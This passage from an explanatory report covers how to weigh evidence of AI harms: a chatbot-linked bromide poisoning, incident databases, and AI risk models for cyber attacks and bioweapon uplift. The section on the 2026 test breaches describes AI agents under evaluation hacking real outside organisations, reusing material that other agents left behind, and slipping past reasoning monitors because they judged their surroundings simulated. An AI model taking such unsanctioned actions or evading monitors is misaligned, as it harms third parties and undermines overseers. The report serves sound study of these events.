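| 6. Placebo | 0 | 0 | Would a web search have given the same answer? |
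| 7. Toxic level in the body | +1 | 0 | Does the log contain the harmful answer? |
| 8. Dose | 0 | 0 | Did longer use or more explicit advice bring more harm? |
| 9. Earlier reactions | 0 | 0 | Had the person acted on a chatbot's advice before? |
| 10. Objective evidence | +1 | +1 | Keep, and add: did the person act on the answer as given? |
| Total | 5 to 8: probable | 2: possible | |

The link between bromide and the illness is well supported. Doctors have long recognized bromism, the blood test was decisive, and the man improved over three weeks of treatment. He also had vitamin deficiencies and took an antipsychotic drug in hospital, which complicates questions 3 and 5. However, the grade is "probable" even with the lowest score on question 5.

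The link to ChatGPT rests almost entirely on the man's own account. His doctors had no record of the conversation, so they could not tell what he had asked or what answer he got. They inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. The man had studied nutrition at college and was running what he considered a personal experiment, so another source could have given him the idea. He had not found a substitute for chloride in his earlier reading, which makes another source somewhat less likely but doesn't rule it out.

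His doctors then asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. The reply included bromide and noted that context mattered, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Their query resembles a rechallenge, but a true rechallenge would test whether the man acted on the advice again. The query tests only whether the model can produce such an answer, much as a laboratory might test a suspect batch of pills for a contaminant. Even the full 2 points on question 4 would raise the total only to 4, which is still "possible".

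One repetition is also weak evidence of how often the answer occurs. The case report doesn't give the number of times the doctors asked. If they asked once, their result is compatible with the model naming bromide in as few as 5% of conversations. If they had asked 20 times and got bromide every time, the rate would very probably be above 86%. They would also need to vary the question, because a chemist's question about chloride and a cook's question about table salt may get different replies. A result from 3.5 is also a poor guide to the answer he got from 4.0, and anyone who repeats the test later needs the old model to be available.

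The conversation log would be far more informative than anything else on the list. It could show that ChatGPT recommended bromide for food, that it mentioned bromide only for cleaning, as the doctors thought likely, or that it never mentioned bromide. If the log showed a recommendation for food, the total would rise by only 1. If it showed no mention of bromide, the claim against ChatGPT would fail, yet the original scale subtracts no points for the absence of a toxic dose. An AI version of the questionnaire should therefore give the log much more weight, and assessors should grade a report without one no higher than "possible" unless other records establish what the system answered.

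A log can show what the model answered without showing that the answer made a difference. The case report compares ChatGPT with a medical expert, who would very probably not have suggested sodium bromide. To judge whether ChatGPT's answer caused the harm, the better comparison is with what the man would otherwise have done, such as searching the web. *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI referred Live Science to its terms, which say that users should not rely on its output as a sole source and that its services are not for treating health conditions. Those terms may affect who is liable, but they don't help determine whether the answer led him to take bromide.

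### What incident databases can support

The AI Incident Database, an open collection of AI incidents, lists the bromide case under a title in which ChatGPT "reportedly" suggested the substitute, "leading to" bromism. The title combines a possible causal link with a probable one. The database groups reports of the same event under one incident, so news coverage of one patient isn't counted as several poisonings, but readers must go back to the reports to judge the strength of the causal evidence. Adding a WHO-UMC grade for each causal link would be an easy improvement.

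According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. Human editors review each submission, and coverage favours English-language media and prominent incidents. Totals for past years change as editors add cases.

Such a count is the product of three quantities: how much people use AI, how often a use causes harm, and what share of the harm reaches the database. If use doubled between the two years and the share reaching the database stayed the same, a 55% rise in the count would mean that harm per use fell by about 22%. Harm per use would have fallen by the same amount if use stayed level and journalists covered twice as large a share of cases. If use and coverage both stayed level, harm per use rose by 55%. The count alone cannot show which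 of these happened because nobody has measured use or coverage for the database.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects reports of AI incidents automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a monitor that draws on a service processing over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort selected events into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm plausibly could have occurred) and unrelated events. The OECD does not independently verify the articles, and it warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be counted as a separate event. A scandal that stays in the news for months may therefore be counted several times.

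The monitor averaged 326 incidents a month over the six months to January 2026, with a peak of 435. The AI Incident Database averaged about 30 a month in 2025, roughly one-eleventh as many. Stanford HAI observes that both collections show a sharp increase. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both depend on the press, and growing interest in stories about AI would raise both counts.

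Incident collections are more useful for showing that a particular kind of harm may exist and what to look for, as the first clotting reports did. They also help answer Naranjo's first question, about previous reports. Disproportionate reporting might work too, because it doesn't require knowing the number of users. An analyst could check whether poisonings make up a larger share of the reports on one chatbot than on others. But with a few hundred incidents a year, most combinations of chatbot and harm would have only one or two cases, and the best-known chatbot would probably attract the most newsworthy stories. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* already tracks how the share of coverage shifts among 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks. However, a theme's share can shrink while the harm grows, if coverage of other themes grows faster.

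A few cases are stronger evidence when the harm is rare. Bromism is now rare, and clots with low platelets are rare enough that a dozen cases stood out. Psychosis is much more common. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) described a new case in a chatbot user, and noted that it is unclear how far such reports reflect illness caused by chatbots rather than illness that was already there. People who are becoming ill may also use chatbots more, in which case the illness would lead to the heavier use rather than result from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million people use a chatbot and 20 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis each year for other reasons. About 2,000 users would fall ill by coincidence, so even a hundred published cases would not show an excess. To repeat EMA's comparison of 12 cases with 1.35, an investigator would need the number of users by age and period,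 which developers are best placed to supply, and a count of psychosis among those users that does not depend on which cases reached a journalist.

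## The AI test breaches of 2026: counting evidence that is not independent

EMA's comparison of 12 clotting cases with an expected 1.35 worked because the 12 patients fell ill separately. Reports about AI systems are often less independent than they look. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that AI models under test had entered outside organisations' systems. Anyone who uses those reports has to decide how many independent pieces of evidence about AI they provide.

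### Six disclosures

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents, all in tests built by Irregular, an Israeli company that AI developers hire to assess their models' security risks. Anthropic later found a fourth in Irregular's tests. OpenAI, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, then made similar announcements. Google confirmed its case only after the Wall Street Journal reported it, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026).

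| Made public in 2026 | Developer of the models | Tests | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | OpenAI's own | The security company CrowdStrike; investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Irregular's | Anthropic and Irregular; METR has agreed to investigate |
| 4 August | OpenAI | Irregular's | Irregular |
| 4 August | Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI's | AISI, which plans an outside review by METR |
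| 5 August | Meta | Irregular's | Irregular and Meta |
| 18 September | Google | Irregular's | Irregular and Google |

The Hugging Face breach has produced the most reports, but they all describe one event. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI published its own report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day, 26 August. The outside report makes OpenAI's account of the breach more credible, but it adds no evidence about how often such breaches occur. It is also only a partly independent check, because both reports depend on OpenAI's records.

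The disclosures about Irregular's tests followed OpenAI's first disclosure because one search led to the next, so their timing is also poor evidence that breaches had suddenly become more common. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's first disclosure and told Irregular what it had found on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July and Google at about the same time. But Google's case dated from May, and the earliest of Anthropic's from January. AISI found its case separately, when its own security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July.

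### One contractor, four developers

Four of the six disclosures concern Irregular's tests, which were supposed to be sealed off from the internet but were not. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the disclosures after 30 July all refer to the same underlying issue and are not materially separate. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that Irregular told Reuters Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's. An unnamed source quoted in Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* placed OpenAI's case in the same evaluation too.

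Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, in which the name of an invented company matched a real website. Irregular has a commercial interest in presenting several embarrassing incidents as one, and Anthropic's account partly contradicts its explanation. Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The matching name fits only one of those three, along with OpenAI's case and one of Google's three. Anthropic's incidents do share the mistaken internet connection.

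Press coverage can also merge separate events. The Irish Times places Irregular at the centre of the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI (2026) stated on 4 August that its case involving Irregular was separate. OpenAI itself ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, so its statement is the better evidence.

The six disclosures therefore stem from three sets of tests, run by OpenAI, Irregular and AISI. Even these three are not fully independent, because in each one the testers had weakened the safeguards that normally block hacking.

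### The effective number of items

A formula from statistics shows how much such links matter. Treat each report as a measurement of the same quantity, with a variance (a measure of random error) of σ². Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two reports, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The sum of n reports has n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

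σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The average of m independent reports would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of items:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Four reports with a correlation of r = 0.5 provide as much evidence as 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6 independent ones. Adding more reports of the same kind helps very little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, or 2 here.

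The same correction applies to likelihood ratios if the evidence follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and is equally correlated, with the same spread and correlation whether or not the hypothesis is true. The assessor adds the logarithms of the ratios, which are Good's weights of evidence, and divides the total by 1 + (n − 1)r.

Suppose each of four reports alone would have a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of some claim about AI models. Each report then has a weight of 4.8 decibans, and the four together have 19.1. Dividing the total by 2.5 to allow for dependence between the reports leaves 7.6 decibans, a likelihood ratio of about 6. If the reports were independent, the likelihood ratio would be 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. An assessor who started at odds of 1 to 4 would reach a probability of 59% with the correction and 95% without it.

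Here r is the correlation that would remain between the reports' errors once the truth or falsity of the claim is fixed. An assessor should not discount reports for agreeing because the claim is true. Nobody has measured r for the 2026 breaches, so 0.5 is only an illustration. The four reports would have a joint ratio of 81 if r were 0 and 3 if r were 1.

The assumption of equal correlation also fits these reports badly. Suppose instead that the Hugging Face breach is unrelated to the rest, and that the reports from Anthropic, Meta and Google have a correlation of 0.8 because of their shared contractor. Those three count as 1.15 independent reports. Adding the Hugging Face breach brings the total to 2.15 and the joint likelihood ratio to about 11.

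### AISI's 122 runs

The same problem arises within a single test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 evaluation runs of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had allowed internet access so that the models could download tools. It found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, and no evidence of resulting harm.

The 19 actions fell in only 10 of the 122 runs, so a model went out of bounds in 8% of runs. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 16%, which is too high because it counts some runs more than once. An agent that starts on a forbidden plan will usually take several steps to carry it out, and each step may count as another action. If one decision produced all the steps, their correlation is 1 and the formula gives an effective number of 1, however many steps there are. AISI likewise says that the actions "clustered into a few connected behaviours".

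The choice of unit changes the comparison between models.

| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to this behaviour and the 19 actions were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol would account for two or fewer of the actions about once in 630 such tests. If the models were equally prone but only the 10 runs were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol would account for one or none of the runs about once in 40 tests. Both results suggest a real difference between the models, but counting actions makes the evidence look about 15 times stronger than it is.

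Even the 10 runs were not fully separate. One agent left messages and other material in public, and later agents found and used it. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions reused something that another developer's agent had left behind, so its run might have gone differently if the other model had not been tested at the same time. AISI also found that in several runs a mistake in the task instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. Some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way, so the mistake does not explain everything.

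Suppose, for illustration, that the nine Mythos 5 runs came from four separate lines of activity. A result this lopsided would then occur by chance about one time in four. Counting runs is much better than counting actions, but AISI would need to trace which runs influenced which before anyone could put a firm figure on the difference.

Even counting by run overstates the independent evidence from Anthropic's own incidents. Anthropic counts seven runs across its four incidents, but four of the seven involved the same model (Claude Opus 4.7), scenario and target. Those four show that the behaviour was repeatable under those conditions, but they all stemmed from a single unlucky choice of company name.

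### Other ways to count twice

Suppose two benchmarks of 100 questions each share 40 questions. If the questions are otherwise unrelated, the scores have a correlation of 0.4, and their average gives as much information as 1.4 benchmarks with no shared questions. Counting each of the 160 different questions once is slightly better, equivalent to 1.6 benchmarks.

Leaked questions are harder to correct for. If a model's training data included a public question bank that five benchmarks drew from, high scores on all five could reflect memory rather than ability. If every test has the same flaw, an evaluator has no unaffected result to compare them with.

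The same problem arises with experts who have read the same papers. If ten specialists give estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, the panel is equivalent to 2.7 independent experts, and adding more specialists with the same correlation could not raise that number above 3.3. In an elicitation about AI-aided weapons, most of the panel might be relying on one uplift study. An assessor who then enters both the panel's estimate and the study would be counting the study twice.

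Reports that cite one another also make evidence look more independent than it is, as the retracted review of Roundup did for 25 years. The Irish Times and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* both based their reports of Google's breaches on the Wall Street Journal's story and Google's confirmation of it.

A check can also share the weaknesses of what it checks. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, using a first filter that flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is a useful test of the scan, but Anthropic's earlier searches had also been able to detect them. Anthropic also found that some of its monitors, which look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, would have missed the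 Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning described the surroundings as simulated. Claude may have missed other transcripts for similar reasons, so a reviewer built on a different developer's model, or a random sample read by people, would be a more independent check.

### Grouping before weighing

Assessors can avoid most double counting by tracing each item to its origin before weighing it. IARC's working group did this when it treated three overlapping studies from the PFOA factory area as one set. For a report of an AI incident, assessors would need to record the event, who found it, the test environment, the contractor and the model version. They could then give each group of linked items a single weight, and repeat the calculation with higher and lower correlations. A conclusion that holds at a ratio of 81 but not at 3 depends on the untested assumption that the items are independent.

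Assessors should also choose the unit of counting in advance. AISI could not have foreseen these particular actions, but it could have decided beforehand to report any departure from the rules per run.

New evidence adds more if it does not share a cause with the old evidence. Another case from Irregular's tests would add little compared with the same scenarios rebuilt by a different contractor. Re-running a model shows whether one outcome was typical. In July, Anthropic noted that its most recent model had stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. It called the pattern across its three models consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents. When Anthropic later restarted the most recent model from points within the same run, the attack usually continued.

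Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These repeated trials are much better evidence of differences between models than single incidents are, but Anthropic made the models, designed the tests and judged the results. According to The Decoder, METR says outside investigators need to be able to run the models themselves and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. METR has examined OpenAI's breach, has agreed to examine Anthropic's and may examine AISI's. If its methods miss a kind of problem, all three reviews will miss it, so it would help if a different organisation did at least one of them.

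### When a shared cause is informative

How far the Irregular cases count as independent evidence depends on the claim. For the claim that testing companies in general fail to contain models, four reports about one company are close to a single item. For the claim that such behaviour is not peculiar to one developer's models, the shared contractor is an advantage. Models from four developers met similar faulty conditions, much as a toxicologist might give four strains of rat the same dose. Some runs of each ended in a breach, which poor training at one developer cannot explain.

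The advantage is limited because the models may share training methods, and because Anthropic and OpenAI both say their models had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic accepts that a correct prompt might have changed what Claude did. Irregular says such breaches occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. The cases are good evidence that models from several developers can behave this way when given misleading instructions, but weak evidence about how models behave when they know they are online.

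A shared cause also matters for risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. If that is right, there were fewer separate failures, but simultaneous failures are more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four developers has a 5% chance of a serious containment failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, all four happen in the same year about six times in a million. If one contractor runs the tests for all four, and its mistakes are the only cause and affect every developer, the chance is 5%. Developers could lower that figure by using different contractors, which would also make their future incident reports more independent.

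## AI-aided cyber attacks: turning mixed evidence into a probability

Correcting for shared causes shows how much weight to give a set of linked reports, but not how to combine it with other kinds of evidence, such as benchmark scores and expert opinion. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has made perhaps the most explicit proposal for doing this by calculation. Murray and colleagues set out the method in December 2025, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied it to nine kinds of cyber attack. The method estimates harm as a range of annual losses in dollars, which a company rating such as OpenAI's "Critical" for cyber does not do.

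### The six steps

1. Define the scenarios. In the researchers' example, types of attacker, target and attack could combine in 560 ways. They chose nine, favouring attacks that have been common and that they expected AI to make easier.
2. Break each scenario into the four factors that multiply to give the risk: attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage.
3. Estimate each factor as it would be without AI. This is the baseline.
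4. Choose measurable indicators of what an AI system can do. So far these are all benchmarks.
5. Ask experts what value each factor would take if attackers had an AI system that could do benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range that one expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times with different experts.

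The chance of success covers several steps, and the attacker must complete all of them:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × P(step 3 given steps 1 and 2) × …

Because each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, the multiplication does not require the steps to be independent.

### Ransomware against small firms

In one of the nine models, criminal groups of about ten people attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. They steal data, lock the firms' files and demand payment.

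| Factor | Best estimate | Plausible range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 1 to 40 | An estimate of 700 criminal affiliates, narrowed by a series of percentages |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Three rough calculations, giving 150, 350 and 400 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | A separate range for each step | Industry surveys and judgement about typical defences |
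| Damage per success | About $0.8 million | $0.3 million to $1.5 million for recovery, plus $50,000 to $400,000 for ransom | Industry surveys |

The expected annual loss is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million.

The baseline already depends heavily on judgement. The researchers first estimated the number of attempts from records suggesting three to four successful attacks a year per criminal, or about 35 for a group of ten. At an assumed success rate of 10%, that means 350 attempts. But their final figures of 200 attempts and a 6.4% success rate imply only 13 successes. Most of the records count victims per "affiliate", a word the paper also uses for a whole group. If an affiliate is a group, the records imply three or four successes a year for the whole group. The same evidence could therefore support a baseline anywhere from about $28 million to $280 million.

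The estimated chance of success is also sensitive to small errors in the estimates for each step. The model has eleven steps, two of which the researchers treat as almost certain to succeed. The other nine must average about 74% to give 6.4% overall. Raising each of the nine by five percentage points would give 11.6% overall, and lowering each by five points would give 3.4%.

Murray and colleagues checked the baseline against an outside figure. Scaled up to all the criminals they think do this work, their model implies about $600 million a year in ransom payments, compared with a reported $813 million in 2024. The rough match is reassuring, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage in the model, and the number of criminals is their own estimate.

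### Adding AI

The researchers used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that an AI system must find, exploit or repair. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark as capability levels. For each factor and level, an expert then estimated what the factor would be if the task at that level were the hardest the AI could do reliably.

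An evaluator who tests a new model can look up its level on this scale without consulting the experts again. An earlier SaferAI study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tried the idea with one benchmark and one factor.

Incident reports, criminal cases and industry surveys inform the baseline, and benchmarks inform only the effect of AI. Red teaming and uplift studies are not used because the researchers consider them too costly and short-lived. Expert judgement is used throughout. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data link benchmark scores to attacks, so experts must judge that link, and the whole estimated effect of AI comes from elicitation.

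Some of the links between the benchmarks and what they are used to predict are weak. For example, the researchers used Cybench to predict how ransom negotiations would go because some of its tasks involve cryptography, though they noted that neither of their two benchmarks is ideal for this.

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop led by experienced forecasters and estimated again. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates per round for the ransomware model alone, so the researchers used human experts only for that model.

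For all nine models, they also used an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different cybersecurity experts. One human specialist checked the resulting estimates for implausible values. On the ransomware model, the two sets of estimates compare as follows:

- For probabilities, the simulated experts' answers were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away.
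- For quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage, the simulated experts' answers were up to 70% lower.
- For the total increase in risk, the human estimate was sometimes more than ten times as high.

Modest disagreements about each factor produce a large gap in the total because the factors multiply. If the simulated experts estimated the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage at half the human experts' figures, their total would be one eighth as large.

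The human experts also disagreed, especially about quantities at high levels of AI capability. One gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task. The simulated experts agreed more closely, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because five personas of one model probably share most of its errors. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI, which makes no sense when the more capable system can do everything the other can.

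The simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware model were:

| | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that can do every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|
| Groups, most likely value | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year, most likely value | 215 | 250 |
| Annual loss, most likely value | $103 million | $196 million |
| Annual loss, 5th to 95th percentile | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

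The $103 million is not directly comparable with the $102 million baseline, because it is the peak of a lopsided distribution and the baseline is a simple product. In the first column, the top of the range for annual loss is about 200 times the bottom, while the most likely loss slightly less than doubles between the columns. The comparison between columns is probably more reliable than either total, because much of the uncertainty, such as how many criminals there are, affects both. The first column is also out of date, since it describes AI that could do 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, eleven months before OpenAI rated a model Critical for cyber.

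Across the nine models, the estimates imply that the AI of October 2025 raised the risk in seven. In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce it. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might slow skilled attackers down, but Murray and colleagues also traced the result to the width of the estimates. They calculate the average of many quantities as:

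average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline for some quantity ranges from 0 to 100, with 10 most likely and an average of 23. If a simulated expert's estimate has the same most likely value but a range of 0 to 20, the average falls to 10. The estimated risk then drops by more than half, even though the most likely value is still 10.

### Other sources of probabilities

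Success rates estimated from incidents in the news, which automated monitors collect by the thousand, are likely to be too high because failed attacks are seldom reported. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 attacks succeed, and that journalists report half of the successes and 2% of the failures. Then about 74% of the reported attacks will have succeeded. Counts of attempts can make the success rate look too low, because they may include every automated probe. Murray and colleagues found a figure of 493 million ransomware attempts in a year, which would mean about 500 a day for each criminal in their estimate.

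Better incident records help with these estimates. Rodriguez and colleagues, whose 2025 work Murray and colleagues discuss, drew on more than 12,000 real incidents of AI use in cyber attacks. They identified the steps that take at least 10% of an attacker's resources and measured how much AI cuts the cost of each. Cost is easier to measure in a trial than the probability of a successful crime. But SaferAI's method tries to estimate the number of extra attacks, and that number does not follow directly from a fall in cost.

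The probabilistic risk assessment framework that Wisakanto and colleagues published in April 2025 is broader and coarser. Assessors start from a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, and search systematically for ways these could lead to harm. They then estimate:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

They choose probability bands that each span orders of magnitude, rather than exact probabilities, and combine likelihood with severity in a ten-level matrix. Murray and colleagues consider the search systematic but say it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. The wide bands suit the evidence better than a figure such as $103 million, since SaferAI's own range for that loss spans more than two orders of magnitude. But a safeguard that halved the risk might not move it to a different band.

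### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly say that the dollar figures look more precise than the evidence allows. The researchers reply that numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, while words like "significant" do not. They recommend using the exact figures only for comparisons, not for decisions. They also argue that numbers can be proved wrong, so if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay level, somebody should review the model. With a 200-fold range, however, few annual totals would contradict it. Predictions about single factors are easier to test, which is a good reason to publish the factors separately. For example, Murray and colleagues predict that attacks of this kind per group should rise noticeably once AI can do all of BountyBench.

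The benchmarks may also be poor guides to real attacks. Adam Swanda, one of the nine models' co-authors, had earlier co-written the paper *LLM cyber evaluations don't capture real-world risk*. A system that solves a competition puzzle may fail in a company's untidy network, and neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which many attacks rely on. The researchers would prefer controlled trials of attackers with and without AI, but they say that, cost aside, such trials are sometimes impossible (nobody can run one with a foreign intelligence service) and can cover only systems that already exist. They hope to predict the results of cyber uplift studies in advance and publish the predictions. That would be the most useful test, because it would check the link from benchmark scores to real attacks, which now rests on judgement alone.

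The scenarios also leave out some kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues admit a bias towards attacks that have happened before, but they expected novel ones to be a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. One scenario they gave as an example of an omission was an AI agent acting as the attacker. About seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, without direction from any criminal. None of the nine models covers such an event. The researchers may still be right about the size of the losses, but a method based on past crime could not have given warning of it. They also say that their method probably underestimates rare, very large losses, which need separate models.

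The estimates are also higher because the models assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards and that defenders do not improve in response. The researchers justify these assumptions by saying that people still circumvent the safeguards of leading AI systems and that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders. They suggest multiplying the estimates by the probability that an attacker gains access, which would be a simple way to show how much a safeguard reduces the risk.

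### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. There are three reasonable answers about rolling a star:

- Belief, the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star.
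- Plausibility, what remains after removing the evidence against it, is 4/6, because two sides certainly have none.
- The probability, judging by the sides you have seen, is 1/3.

Lohn suggests asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for and against an outcome, and treating the rest as ignorance. An expert who puts the evidence for a catastrophe at 25% and the evidence against it at 75% would call its probability 25%. An expert who puts them at 0.1% and 0.3%, with 99.6% ignorance, would give the same probability, although the two are telling a policymaker very different things.

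The idea can be applied to the ransomware model, with invented numbers. Two experts consider whether an AI that can do every BountyBench task would at least double the losses. One has 60% evidence that it would and is otherwise ignorant. The other has 50% evidence that it would not and is otherwise ignorant. Under Dempster's rule, a standard way to combine such judgements, the calculation is:

1. Evidence for doubling: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.
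2. Evidence against doubling: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.
3. Ignorance: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.
4. Contradiction: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The rule discards this and divides the other three by 0.70.

Belief in a doubling is then 43% and plausibility is 71%. The rule assumes that the experts' evidence is independent. These figures also don't show the 30% disagreement that the rule discards, so an assessor should report it as well.

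Lohn mainly criticizes probability estimates of existential catastrophe, which has no track record. He accepts that probability often suits cyber intrusions, which are common enough to produce statistics. That supports using it for SaferAI's baseline. The effect of AI is closer to the die with unseen sides, and the simulation handles ignorance about that effect badly. An expert who knows less may give a wider, lopsided range, which can raise the average loss without any more evidence of harm. SaferAI could instead calculate the loss twice, once with only the AI effects that experts have positive evidence for, and once with every effect the evidence has not ruled out.

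## AI help with biological weapons: combining benchmarks, trials, red teams and expert judgement

The question in this section is whether current AI models materially help novices towards causing biological harm. Biological attacks are too rare to give a reliable baseline, but several teams have tested whether AI helps people who know little biology. For cyber attacks, by contrast, researchers can count past crimes but have few trials comparing attackers with and without AI help.

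Assessors need to define "materially" before they weigh the evidence. Here it means that AI help at least doubles a novice's chance of completing a hard laboratory task. This threshold is arbitrary, but a vaguer one would let assessors decide what counts after seeing the results.

### Tests of what the models know

The best-known benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), a set of expert-written questions about solving problems in virology labs. To get a question right, a person or model must pick every correct statement from a list, so experts average only about 22%. METR (2026) notes that o3, an OpenAI model from early 2025, did better than 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

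Newer benchmarks give similar results. Every AI agent tested in *ABC-Bench* (2026) beat the median expert on all three kinds of task, which combine biology with programming. The agents did worse on tasks that needed new reasoning instead of published knowledge. According to the Brazilian news report *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (Último Segundo, 2026), Anthropic says that within a year its models reached or passed expert level on some potentially dangerous topics in biology.

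These scores are good evidence of what the models know, but weaker evidence of what a novice can do with that knowledge. The questions use technical vocabulary that a novice may not know. A novice may also act on a wrong answer that an expert might notice. The tests involve no physical work.

### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of questions and computer tasks. Some had several leading AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Novices without AI answered about 5% correctly, and those with it about 17%.

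Accuracy was about three and a half times as high among AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the phrase.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave the novices ample time, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to the experts. The AI models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not make full use of the models.

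AI made no clear difference on one set of tasks, for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. The group without AI scored 58%, and the group with AI scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed most of AI's advantage, since participants no longer had to find the right source.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

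The preregistered main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

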